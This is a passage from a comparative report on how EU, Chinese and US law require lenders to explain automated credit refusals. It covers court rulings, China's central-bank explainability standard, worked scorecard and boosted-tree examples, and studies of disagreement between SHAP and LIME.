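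Lawyers disagree about what Article 86 adds, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, since the directive covers it. The law firm Clyde & Co's article *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) argues that Article 86 can still cover decisions outside the GDPR's definition of an automated decision, and that the duty to explain the AI system's role is broader than anything the Court of Justice has required under the GDPR.

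Górski's reading is persuasive for loans now that the directive applies. It is weaker for phone and electricity contracts, which the directive generally does not cover. If an employee at a phone company weighs an AI-generated score against other information and refuses the customer, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 may be the only one of the three that does.

Article 86's starting date is uncertain too. Clyde & Co gave the date as 2 August 2026, but that was before the EU amended the AI Act. The amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is unclear whether the delay applies to it.

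### Vienna after the ruling

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Vienna court does not appear to have published a decision in CK's case since then, so what the bureau finally had to tell her is unknown. Other Austrian cases show how the authorities have applied the ruling.

Austria's data protection authority acted first, writing to the trade association for credit bureaus on 11 March 2025 (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation must address the individual's own case. Bureaus that failed to explain could face fines.

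In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against a bureau that had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the man who complained, according to *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. The court proceedings revealed that the bureau had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 that rated his creditworthiness as very good. The bureau pleaded trade secrets, but despite repeated requests it never specified which information was secret or submitted it to the court. The judges gave the bureau four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

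An automated decision can be unlawful even if it is well explained. In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled on the case of a customer whom an energy supplier had automatically rejected because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The privacy organisation noyb (2025), which represented the customer, reported that the authority ordered an explanation, found the automated score itself unlawful and barred KSV1870 from automatically scoring him again without his consent. The decision was not final, and noyb expected an appeal.

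Austria's highest administrative court has since made the right harder to use. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had ordered the bureau to explain the man's score because it could be decisive in this way. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It held that this possibility was not enough, and that the lower court had not established that the company made any particular decision about the man, or how it affected him.

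This favours people like CK, who know that a company turned them down. It is a much greater obstacle for online shoppers who never see the option to pay by invoice. The shop's records probably contain the evidence of what happened, but the bureau has to provide the explanation. To know when it owes one, a bureau would need its clients to report how they used each score.

On the same day, the court ruled on the statistics behind a score. A consumer had argued that the values a bureau used for people of his age and place of residence were his personal data. The court accepted that a score is personal data but held that the general statistics used to produce it are not, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. So he couldn't obtain them through his general right to see his own data. The court left open whether a bureau has to disclose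 them under Article 15(1)(h), as part of the logic.

That open question could decide how useful many Austrian explanations are. In *Secret scoring* (2026), a call to join a class action against the bureau CRIF, noyb alleges that address, gender and age are the main basis of the score for 90 per cent of the people CRIF rates. If that is right, the applicant already knows all the personal data involved, but not how the bureau gets from an address to a probability of default, which may depend almost entirely on the statistics.

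### Germany's courts and the Hamburg fine

German courts have required more detail about the individual result. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth held that a credit bureau must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight. The bureau's trade secrets did not defeat the claim. PPC Land reports that a court in Wiesbaden likewise ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent.

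Before the CK judgment, some courts in Amsterdam and Austria required disclosure of only the weights a model gives its factors across all cases, according to Górski. Such a global explanation can mislead an individual applicant, because a model might give income half the weight on average while a poor credit history decides that person's case.

The courts' different emphases lead engineers to different tools. Explaining "which inputs, in what way and with what weight" seems to call for feature attribution, which could be done with Shapley values. The Court of Justice's suggestion calls for counterfactuals. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* places a global explanation before the decision and a local one after it. This matches the GDPR fairly well, because Articles 13 and 14 also require companies to provide information about automated decisions without waiting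 for a request.

Regulators can fine companies that fail to explain automated decisions. On 30 September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that had used algorithms to reject credit card applications without human involvement. When some applicants with good credit asked why it had rejected them, the company did not give adequate reasons, according to Clyde & Co. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company cooperated. The case concerned a failure to explain, so it offers little guidance on which form of explanation would have been adequate.

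### Whether an explanation has to justify the decision

Górski argues that even a good technical explanation of a model's calculations does not tell an applicant why the lender was entitled to act on them. Engineers developed explanation tools to find faults in their models. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give written reasons that connect the facts to the law, not to describe which neurons fired while the judge was considering the case.

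The same comparison applies when a bank buys a score from a credit bureau. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and the bank likewise shouldn't just tell an applicant that the score was too low. Górski wants the bank to state the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal.

Existing rules offer some support for this. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on information about the consumer's finances that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. EU guidelines on automated decisions, which the Court of Justice cited in CK's case, advise companies to explain why they consider each category of data relevant. But while the judgment requires the company to explain how it used the data, it doesn't expressly require the company to defend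 its choice of data.

Górski's empirical evidence is weaker than the legal argument. In earlier studies that Górski co-wrote, lawyers struggled to understand the output of explanation tools, including passages that software had marked as important. Those lawyers were looking at legal and tax material, and refused borrowers might find one plain sentence about their income easier to understand.

That is the main case for counterfactuals. A bureau can also provide one without publishing its formula, which leaves less room for disputes over trade secrets. A counterfactual may show the applicant what to do next, such as cancelling a credit card, but it can be useful even if nobody could act on it. In one of Górski's examples, a lender tells a 55-year-old that the application would have succeeded at the age of 50. The applicant can't become younger, but now knows that age decided the outcome and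 can use this in a discrimination claim.

But a company that can choose among several true counterfactuals could mention income and leave out the address. For complex models, the advice may also be too long to follow, as it often was in Blattner and Spiess's tests. A counterfactual also gives no reason why the factor should count at all, and Górski wants a justification to supply that reason.

A justification carries a bigger risk. An appeal court can overturn a judge's decision if the written reasons don't support it, but a lender could write a sensible justification for a refusal that the model had based on something else. Górski suggests that language models, supported by a layer of logical rules, could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, but acknowledges that they can present false information as fact. A fluent letter would make it harder for the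 applicant to notice that the refusal had a different basis. CK's dispute began with a similar problem, because what the bureau told her didn't fit the refusal.

Because the company must explain what it "actually applied", a justification alone is not enough, and a lender that followed Górski's advice would still have to describe the calculation faithfully. A bureau could do both in a short letter by saying that the applicant would have passed with an address in another district, and that it uses addresses because more people in the applicant's district fail to pay their bills. The applicant learns from the first statement what decided the case and can challenge the reasoning in the second, for instance by showing that they have always paid their own bills.

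## A credit model in China: the central bank's evaluation standard

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November 2021, gives loan applicants the right to ask a lender to explain a refusal based on an automated assessment. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, had already published a much more detailed standard on explaining financial models. But a bank can meet that standard without being able to explain an individual refusal to the applicant.

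### The right in Article 24

When a company uses automated decision-making in a way that has a major impact on someone's rights and interests, Article 24 lets that person require an explanation and reject any decision made solely by automated means. The law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to assess someone's habits, interests or financial, health or credit status and to make a decision. Credit scoring is an obvious example, although the law does not specify when a refused loan counts as a major impact.

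The word "solely" appears only in the right to reject a decision. Chinese borrowers can therefore argue, as applicants under the GDPR cannot, that a lender owes them an explanation even if a loan officer approved the software's recommendation. The lender could reply that the law's definition of automated decision-making requires the program to make the decision as well as assess the borrower.

Article 24 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not specify its content, whereas American lenders must name the principal reasons and the Court of Justice requires European companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. *算法透明层次论* (roughly, "levels of algorithmic transparency"; An, 2023) calls Article 24 too general and abstract, with key questions unanswered. Under Article 48, borrowers can also ask a company to explain its general rules for handling personal data,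 but the explanation need not mention their own case.

The duty to explain falls on whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. If a bank hires a technology firm to run a model on its instructions, the bank owes the explanation. If the two decide jointly, the borrower can ask either one for it. This partly prevents the problem in the SCHUFA case, where the credit bureau and the lender could each have said the other was responsible. But a bureau that calculates scores for its own purposes and sells them to lenders may not be a joint decision-maker, and Article 24 doesn't specify whether a score can itself be a decision.

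Under the law, a company that refuses a borrower's request for an explanation must give its reasons, and the borrower can sue. Legislators added the right to sue in the last round of amendments, in August 2021. Fines for serious violations of the law can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Companies must also assess the impact on individuals before they use automated decision-making, and keep the report for at least three years. The report must cover legality, risks and safeguards, but the law does not expressly require it to cover whether the company can explain its decisions.

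### A standard older than the law

The central bank issued its standard, *Evaluation Specification of Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Financial Application* (JR/T 0221-2021), on 26 March 2021, five months before legislators adopted the law. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang, 2024) describes such industry standards as "not legally binding". The standard involves no registration, unlike the algorithm filing that some online services must make with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

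Half of the 28 organisations that drafted JR/T 0221 were commercial banks, including the largest state-owned ones. Baidu, Huawei and Tencent's cloud business also took part. Many of the companies whose models the standard covers therefore helped decide how assessors should evaluate those models.

The standard covers security, explainability, accuracy and speed. It is stricter for "funds scenarios" than for other uses, and although it doesn't define the term, lending presumably qualifies.

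According to the standard, the more explainable an algorithm is, the clearer its internal logic, decision process and intended goal are. The standard doesn't specify who should find them clear, but most of its explainability requirements would mean little to anyone outside the bank. They include monitoring a model's hardware use and protecting the modellers' accounts with passwords. An distinguishes transparency centred on the model from transparency centred on the user. The standard's explainability section is almost entirely about the model, while Article 24 is meant to help the user.

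Some of these internal records could still help a borrower. The bank should keep old versions of each model, along with its parameters, input features and the name of whoever built it. But to explain an old score, as Austrian bureaus have had to do, the bank would also need the applicant's data from that time, which the Chinese standard does not expressly require it to keep.

### Coefficients and trees

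For a regression model, such as a traditional scorecard, the system should display statistics including the coefficients and the t-test and F-test results. A coefficient shows how much the output changes when one input rises by one unit. A t-test checks whether that input's apparent effect could easily be due to chance, and an F-test does the same for a group of inputs.

In scenarios involving funds, the system should also show measures such as R² and the mean squared error. These describe how well the model fits the data, but even a model that predicts defaults very accurately may not give a borrower a usable reason for being refused.

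For a decision tree, the system should draw the tree and, in funds scenarios, explain its rules. A bank could easily turn either kind of display into an explanation for an applicant by following their path through the tree, or by using the coefficients to calculate how many points they lost on each factor, much as an American lender does with a scorecard. The standard doesn't require the bank to do so.

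The standard also covers the features used as inputs to simple models. Each feature's definition should make business sense, and the bank should record how it calculated the feature from the raw data. In funds scenarios, the bank may combine categories, such as being self-employed and having a mortgage, but it may not create complicated features with no business meaning. Its choice of features must have at least one statistical basis and must not be discriminatory.

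These input requirements do not apply to deep learning or to ensemble models such as XGBoost, which combine many smaller models. The exemption makes some sense for a neural network that learns its own features from images or raw text. It is much harder to justify for an XGBoost credit model, whose inputs are usually named columns such as income and card balance.

The exemption also weakens protection against discrimination. An XGBoost model is exempt from the rule against discriminatory feature selection. A more general rule still applies, which bars bias over skin colour, sex, nationality, age or health in the objective function, the quantity the model learns to minimise or maximise. In a credit model, this function usually measures only prediction errors. A bank could therefore have a neutral objective function and still use a borrower's age as an input.

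### Nine ways to explain a complex model

A bank that uses an ensemble or deep learning model should first state why its business needs one. The standard doesn't specify what counts as a need, such as how much more accurate the model must be than a simple one.

The bank then chooses from two lists of methods. The first has six model-agnostic methods, which work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. The second has three methods based on samples, meaning individual records. In funds scenarios, the bank needs any three methods from the first list and any two from the second, while in other scenarios one from each is enough.

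| Method | What it describes | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-agnostic** | | |
| Partial dependence plot | The average effect of a feature | The function and the plot |
| Individual conditional expectation | How the output for one case changes with a feature | Two versions of the curves |
| Accumulated local effects | The average effect of a feature, added up from small changes | The accumulated effect, and the joint effect of two closely related features |
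| Global surrogate | The whole model, imitated by a simpler one | An interpretable surrogate whose similarity to the original can be measured |
| Local surrogate | The model's behaviour around one case | A simple model fitted to similar cases |
| Shapley values | Each feature's share of an output | A division of the output among features, preferably with SHAP |
| **Sample-based** | | |
| Counterfactual test | Whether reversing a feature reverses the outcome | The result of the test |
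| Representative and unrepresentative samples | Which records are typical of the data and which are not | Labelled samples with a description |
| Influential samples | The training records that most affected the model | A function that finds them |

The standard is far more specific than the American guidance for bank examiners, which lets banks choose the method. A Chinese engineer can turn the two lists into software features almost line by line.

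Because banks can choose among the methods, a bank could meet the requirement for funds scenarios without using any method that directly explains why a particular borrower was refused. It could pick partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects and a global surrogate from the first list, then representative and influential samples from the second. All five describe the model or its data as a whole.

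A bank that expects requests under Article 24 would do better to choose Shapley values and the counterfactual test, because it would then have software that can examine a single case. Someone would still have to turn the results into a letter the borrower can understand.

### What assessors check

The standard lists seven ways to assess a model, including reading documents, interviewing staff, inspecting code and running tests. Another is "viewing the system", which means looking at items such as logs, settings and configuration files.

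Of the 40 requirements in the explainability section, 30 involve viewing the system, and most of the others involve reading documents or code. Only the counterfactual requirement involves running the model on data to test it, and a bank can avoid it by choosing the other two sample-based methods. An assessor could therefore pass a complex credit model after confirming that the explanation software exists, without testing whether its explanations are right.

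The central bank set numerical targets elsewhere in the standard, but none in the explainability section. In funds scenarios, a model that sorts customers into two groups should reach an AUC of at least 0.75. For a credit model, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. When imitation samples make up 10 per cent of the test data, accuracy should change by no more than 0.07. For explainability, a bank should be able to use R² to measure how similar a global surrogate is to the original model, but the standard sets no minimum R², so even a poor imitation could still qualify.

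The listed methods differ in quality. Under the Chinese standard, LIME, a local surrogate that did poorly in Blattner and Spiess's tests, can count as one of the three model-agnostic methods, just as a well-configured version of SHAP can.

A bank could also use both tools and get different answers. *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios* (Zhang, Yue, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a study in which SHAP gave the debt-to-income ratio as the main reason for refusing a loan, while LIME put more weight on the age of the business. When the researchers grouped similar cases by their explanations, the agreement between the two tools was usually only between 0.5 and 0.65. The standard doesn't specify which explanation the bank should rely on, or require it to investigate the difference.

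### A different kind of counterfactual

The counterfactual test is also narrower than a reader might expect from its name. The assessor reverses a feature and checks whether the outcome necessarily reverses too, whereas a counterfactual explanation for a customer starts with the outcome the customer wants.

The earlier scoring example shows the difference. The refused applicant scored 560 but would have scored 640 with a typical income, 660 with a clean payment record and 700 with both.

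| Pass mark | Typical income only | Clean record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 650 | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| 680 | Refused | Refused | Approved |

At a pass mark of 680, reversing one feature at a time never changes the outcome. A reader of the test results might conclude that neither income nor the missed payment decided the case, although together they account for the entire gap between this applicant and a typical customer. A search for a counterfactual explanation could find that changing both changes the outcome.

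Many features also have no obvious opposite. An engineer can reverse "has missed a payment", but could change an income of 80,000 yuan to any number of other values. The word "necessarily" makes the test harder, because a clean payment record might change the decision for one applicant but not for another who has large debts. The standard doesn't specify how many cases to test, or whether the model fails if the outcome stays the same.

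### Limits on what users learn

The security section of JR/T 0221 gives banks a reason to explain less. To guard against reverse-engineering attacks, it directs them to avoid giving users too much information. Under the standard, a bank's design documents should limit feedback to what users need. The bank should also limit how often anyone can probe the algorithm and, in scenarios involving funds, strengthen the model against such attacks.

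Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who apply for loans under invented identities until they find a profile that gets past the fraud checks. If each refusal came with a precise counterfactual, such as the income that would have been enough, the attackers would need far fewer attempts.

But the bank largely decides how much explanation is enough. The assessor tests whether the system follows the bank's own design documents, so a bank that planned to tell customers only "approved" or "refused" might pass. This could conflict with EU law, which requires an individual explanation. In China, a bank could avoid the problem by counting the explanation Article 24 requires among its users' needs. The standard's wording allows this, even though the standard predates the law.

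The standard does require banks to make one disclosure about their algorithms, a warning to users about the algorithms' inherent flaws and the risks of using them. A general warning could meet this requirement without helping a borrower understand a particular refusal.

### Newer standards

A more recent national standard, *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), deals more directly with the people affected. It sets security requirements for automated decisions based on personal information. It has been in force since 1 October 2025, but it is also only recommended. It defines automated decision-making in almost the same words as the Personal Information Protection Law, but divides it into two stages. A program first generates features, such as an estimate of someone's creditworthiness, then uses them to make a decision.

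The standard has headings on informing people before a decision, protecting their rights when it is made, and human intervention. It also has special requirements for credit and insurance assessments. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) lists loan approvals among the situations covered. The headings do not show whether a lender must give the main reasons for a refusal or only a general description of the model.

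The drafters were also different, and included Ant Group, Alibaba, Baidu and the company behind Douyin, along with universities and law firms, but no banks. The standard applies across industries, and regulators and outside assessors can use it to check a company's decisions. The 2023 draft was meant partly to help identify automated decisions that might affect users' legal rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on draft standards regarding security requirements for automated decision-making*.

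The financial industry also has a separate disclosure guideline, JR/T 0287-2023. Supervisory rules require banks to consider explainability as well. Zhang and colleagues report that 2022 guidelines on digital transformation call for explainable and auditable models. Under Article 51 of data security measures from 2024, banks and insurers should review whether a model is reasonable, legitimate and explainable before they use it. A bank could use JR/T 0221 as a checklist for the explainability part of that review.

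Still, Zhang and colleagues argue that there is no authoritative standard for judging explanation methods, and they don't discuss the central bank's JR/T 0221. Their complaint is fair even given that standard, which lists methods but gives no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They want the law to require lenders to give customers a short, understandable account of a model's decision and to let them object to it.

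### Evidence of use

Some banks publicly declare that they meet the central bank's standard. One is aiBank, an online bank founded by China CITIC Bank and Baidu, which both helped draft the standard. In December 2025, aiBank published a list of 19 standards, including JR/T 0221-2021, and marked them all as met. aiBank cited the 2021 edition, which suggests that no revised edition had replaced it by then.

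The declaration contains little information about the bank's models. The entry for JR/T 0221 is a single line under "artificial intelligence" with the word "yes". It doesn't name a model, identify the explanation methods or mention an outside assessor. A customer can't tell whether aiBank uses Shapley values to examine individual refusals or only draws charts of average effects. The declaration doesn't list JR/T 0287-2023 or GB/T 45392-2025, but this doesn't show that the bank ignores them.

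Other accounts of Chinese bank practice are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that WeBank, another online bank, has an anti-money-laundering model that shows how much each feature contributed, so that regulators can review its results. Their source is an article on Baidu's cloud website, and the explanations go to regulators, not to customers.

According to Wang, regulators fined 21 banking institutions a total of 87.6 million yuan in the first quarter of 2022 for problems with data governance and reporting, such as submitting inaccurate or incomplete data. Those fines did not concern explanations to borrowers. Wang recommends adding audits of algorithms and strengthening enforcement by both regulators and private individuals.

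A borrower's lawsuit could clarify what Article 24 requires, as CK's case did for the GDPR. Recommended standards might influence the result. *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases* (Zhou, Meng and Li, 2025) examines how Chinese courts use such standards and advises judges to find a legal basis first, then establish how the standard relates to it. A bank could cite its conformity with JR/T 0221 as evidence that its model is explainable. The borrower would have a strong reply, because Article 24 gives a right to have the decision explained, while a bank can conform to the standard using only methods that describe the model as a whole.

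## One credit model under all three sets of rules: a worked example

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with four factors and approves anyone who scores at least 180. An applicant gets 50 points for income, 30 for card utilisation (the share of their card limits in use), 35 for length of credit history and 50 for recent credit inquiries. The total is 165, so the lender refuses the loan.

### Two lawful answers in the United States

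The commentary on Regulation B lets an American lender compare this applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 47 | −3 | 60 | 10 |
| Card utilisation | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Credit history | 35 | 42 | 7 | 60 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 50 | 48 | −2 | 52 | 2 |
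| Total | 165 | 182 | 17 | 222 | 57 |

The applicant falls furthest short on utilisation when compared with people who barely passed, and on credit history when compared with all applicants. Income counts slightly in the applicant's favour in the first comparison but is the third-largest weakness in the second. Both rankings are lawful. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statute nor the regulation properly defines a "principal reason".

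Shapley values don't settle the matter, because on a scorecard they only reproduce these shortfalls. If utilisation is the first factor to change from the comparison group's average to the applicant's value, the score falls from 182 to 167. If it changes last, the score falls from 180 to 165. The drop is 15 points either way, because the points for one factor never depend on another. For any scorecard that simply adds up points, the Shapley value of factor *i* is therefore

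φᵢ = aᵢ − r̄ᵢ

where aᵢ is the applicant's points and r̄ᵢ is the comparison group's average. The applicant's points are fixed, so whoever chooses the group also chooses the main reason.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues for a comparison close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and should show where the application fell short. By that argument, utilisation is the better main reason here. But the commentary allows the other comparison too, and the CFPB lets lenders calculate the averages while either developing or using the scorecard.

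### Three documents for the scorecard

If the American lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the core of its notice could be very short:

> We are unable to approve your loan application. The principal reasons are:
> 1. Proportion of card limits in use
> 2. Length of credit history

The lender would add any credit score disclosures and the standard notice about discrimination. If it used the all-applicant comparison instead, it would put credit history first and probably add income.

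A European lender has to explain how it used the applicant's data. Suppose the applicant uses 80 per cent of their card limits, and that using between 30 and 50 per cent is worth 45 points. The lender could write:

> We gave you 50 points for your income, 30 for the share of your card limits you use, 35 for the length of your credit history and 50 for the number of recent credit inquiries, a total of 165. We approve applications with at least 180 points. You use 80 per cent of your card limits. If you had used between 30 and 50 per cent, you would have received 45 points for this instead of 30, and your application would have passed with 180 points. An error in your credit report could have affected this result. You can give your point of view, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

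This explanation doesn't need a comparison group, because it compares the applicant with the pass mark. But the lender could truthfully have mentioned credit history instead, since a history worth 50 points would also have brought the total to 180. The lender might also object to revealing the points and bands, which are similar to what the Vienna court's expert wanted in CK's case.

In China, a bank that follows the central bank's JR/T 0221 standard would prepare a file for assessors. For a scorecard built with a regression model, its explainability section might look like this:

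The bank documents the business meaning of each factor, how it calculates the factor from raw data, and the statistical basis for choosing it. Card utilisation, for example, is total card balances divided by total card limits. The documentation also includes the model's coefficients, t-test and F-test results, R² and mean squared error. It keeps a record of earlier versions, parameters, input features and the name of the person who built each version.

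The file doesn't have to mention this applicant or the 165 points. If the applicant asks for an explanation under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, the bank has to write a separate answer.

### Replacing the scorecard with boosted trees

A scorecard gives the same credit utilisation the same points whatever else is in the applicant's record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of two applicants who both use 85 per cent of their limits, one with a clean 15-year credit history and the other with a two-year history and recent late payments. A boosted-tree model such as XGBoost can treat their utilisation differently.

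Suppose the lender switches to such a model, with the same four factors and the same pass mark. The applicant again scores 165, while a typical approved customer scores 197. Of the 32-point difference, inquiries account for 9 points and income for 8. The other 15 come from the combination of high utilisation and a short credit history, neither of which would lower the score alone. Shapley values split those 15 points equally, so the order is now inquiries (9), income (8), then utilisation and credit history (7.5 each).

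An American lender that gives two reasons would therefore name inquiries and income. But if the applicant matched the typical customer on inquiries alone, the score would reach only 174, and on income alone, only 173. Matching on utilisation alone would remove the whole 15-point penalty and get the applicant approved. The lender could avoid this problem by listing all four factors, but with a model that has hundreds of inputs, it would have to leave some out.

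*Navigating Disagreement* uses a similar case to question a procedure for choosing reasons that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. If the credit report had the wrong utilisation figure, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone can also fail. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, fixing one changes nothing, so this method would give neither any weight.

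The lender could keep the sentence about utilisation in its European letter, but it would have to rerun the model to check it. On the scorecard, moving from 80 per cent utilisation to the 30–50 per cent band adds 15 points for everyone. In the new model, the same change adds no points for someone with a long credit history, so the lender can no longer explain its decisions with a fixed table of points.

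The Chinese file would change the most. The coefficients and the requirements for individual inputs would disappear. Instead, the bank would state why its business needs the complex model and apply at least five of the methods listed in the standard. If it chose to run the counterfactual test on this applicant, reversing utilisation or credit history, the two factors missing from the American letter, would change the outcome, while reversing inquiries or income would not.

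### Using one country's document in another

| Document | In the United States | In the EU | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American notice | Meets the duty to give reasons | Too little about how the lender used the data | Might answer an Article 24 request, since the law doesn't specify the content |
| European explanation | Would work if it also listed all the principal reasons and arrived on time | Likely to meet the duty to explain | Probably a good answer to an Article 24 request |
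| Chinese assessment file | Useful to a bank's validators and examiners | Useful as part of a technical file for a court or authority | Serves the assessment, but not the applicant |

The European letter is the best starting point for a shared document. If the lender added the American list of reasons and discrimination notice, that one letter could probably serve this applicant under all three sets of rules, but it could not replace the assessment file.

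France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, makes a similar distinction between readers. *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022) describes the supervisor's four-level scale of explanation: observing what a model does, justifying a result, approximating how the model works, and replicating it through a line-by-line review of the code. The letters to applicants are mostly justifications, and the Chinese file for the boosted-tree model is mostly an approximation.

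### Whether the methods agree

The lender relies on software to explain the boosted-tree model's predictions, and different tools often explain the same prediction differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once, so better software can't remove all the disagreement.

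In a test on credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The rank correlation for the eight shared inputs was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few inputs. Top-ten lists can hide this disagreement, but an American notice usually gives no more than four reasons, so the ranking can change which reasons the applicant sees.

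The same tool can also give different explanations if engineers prepare the data differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped people's ages into bands, much as a scorecard does, without changing the classifier. Across six test conditions, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of cases. Yet in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, SHAP's attribution changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's attributions changed less, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs. A lender that starts grouping an input into bands might therefore send many applicants different reasons while making almost the same decisions.

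The main reason given for refusing an applicant can depend on which barely passing people the applicant is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* describes five simulations, each with 300,000 credit records and 400 refusals to explain. The researchers compared each refused applicant with 50 randomly chosen people who had barely passed, then with the 50 barely passing people whom the model treated most similarly to the applicant. The main reason for refusal changed for 32 per cent of applicants.

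One applicant had a recent serious late payment and used 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random group also used 53 per cent on average, and about half of its members had overdue accounts. Compared with that group, the applicant's late payments were the main reason, and card use didn't count against the applicant at all. Everyone in the similar group had overdue accounts but used only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so card use became the main reason when the applicant was compared with them.

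The random group also produced a surprising second reason, a credit history of more than 24 years. The researchers had built the simulation so that a short history lowered the risk for people with high utilisation. They chose this applicant because the change in reasons was unusually large, so the 32 per cent figure is a better guide to how often the group matters.

### Tests against a known answer

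Two tools can agree and both be wrong, so some researchers test them on data with known answers. The same simulations allow such a test because the researchers wrote the formula for each applicant's true risk. With the comparison group fixed, explanations of the trained model and of the true formula gave the same main reason for 93.2 per cent of refused applicants. In this experiment, choosing a different comparison group changed far more explanations than the model's errors did.

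*Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2022) tested whether explanation tools could recover the factors that mattered most in artificial credit data. It compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. SHAP was more accurate overall, but the results varied considerably with the dataset and the model.

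Alonso-Robisco and Carbó illustrate the method with a dataset of 100,000 loans, 40 inputs and a 3 per cent default rate. They trained XGBoost on 80,000 loans and used SHAP to explain its predictions for the other 20,000. SHAP correctly ranked the most important input first, but it ranked the second most important input third and the third most important eighth. The full study used 250 datasets.

This is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The "true" ranking describes the data, so if XGBoost relied on an input other than the one the researchers had made important, a faithful explanation would look wrong. The ranking also covers all borrowers together, while a refusal letter has to explain one borrower's refusal.

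In its 2021 Tech Sprint, the ACPR also tested participants on a question whose answer the organisers already knew. Four banks helped build nine credit models, which participants could query but not open. For one extra challenge, the organisers trained two models, one of them with extra examples of people who had defaulted without any earlier banking incident. Participants couldn't work out the difference in the time available. Dupont reports that how hard a model was to explain depended mainly on its number of inputs, and that models based on random forests (large collections of decision trees) could be as hard to explain as more complex ones.

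*Navigating Disagreement* shows that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The boosted-tree example shows how two of them can disagree. A comprehensiveness test replaces the refused applicant's values for the factors in the letter with the typical customer's and measures how far the score rises. A sufficiency test can do the reverse, giving the typical customer the applicant's values for those factors and measuring how much of the drop to the applicant's score they reproduce.

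| Factors named in the letter | Rise in the applicant's score | Fall in the typical customer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries and income | 17 | 17 |
| Inquiries and utilisation | 24 | 9 |

Naming utilisation does better on the comprehensiveness test, because improving it removes the 15-point penalty, while naming income does better on the sufficiency test, because high utilisation carries no penalty for a customer with a long credit history. A lender could therefore make either letter look more faithful by choosing the test. A regulator that requires faithful explanations would need to specify which test to use.

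### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten explanation methods by how well they might support compliance with the AI Act. It scores each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT produced the first scores, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

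They then decided which properties each provision requires, giving mandatory ones a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partial ones 0.5. They also excluded methods that produce the wrong kind of explanation. A partial dependence plot, for example, describes the whole model, so it can't explain an individual decision under Article 86.

For Article 86, SHAP scored the maximum 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, where only using few features counted. Its overall score is the average of the three, 0.80.

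| Provision | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
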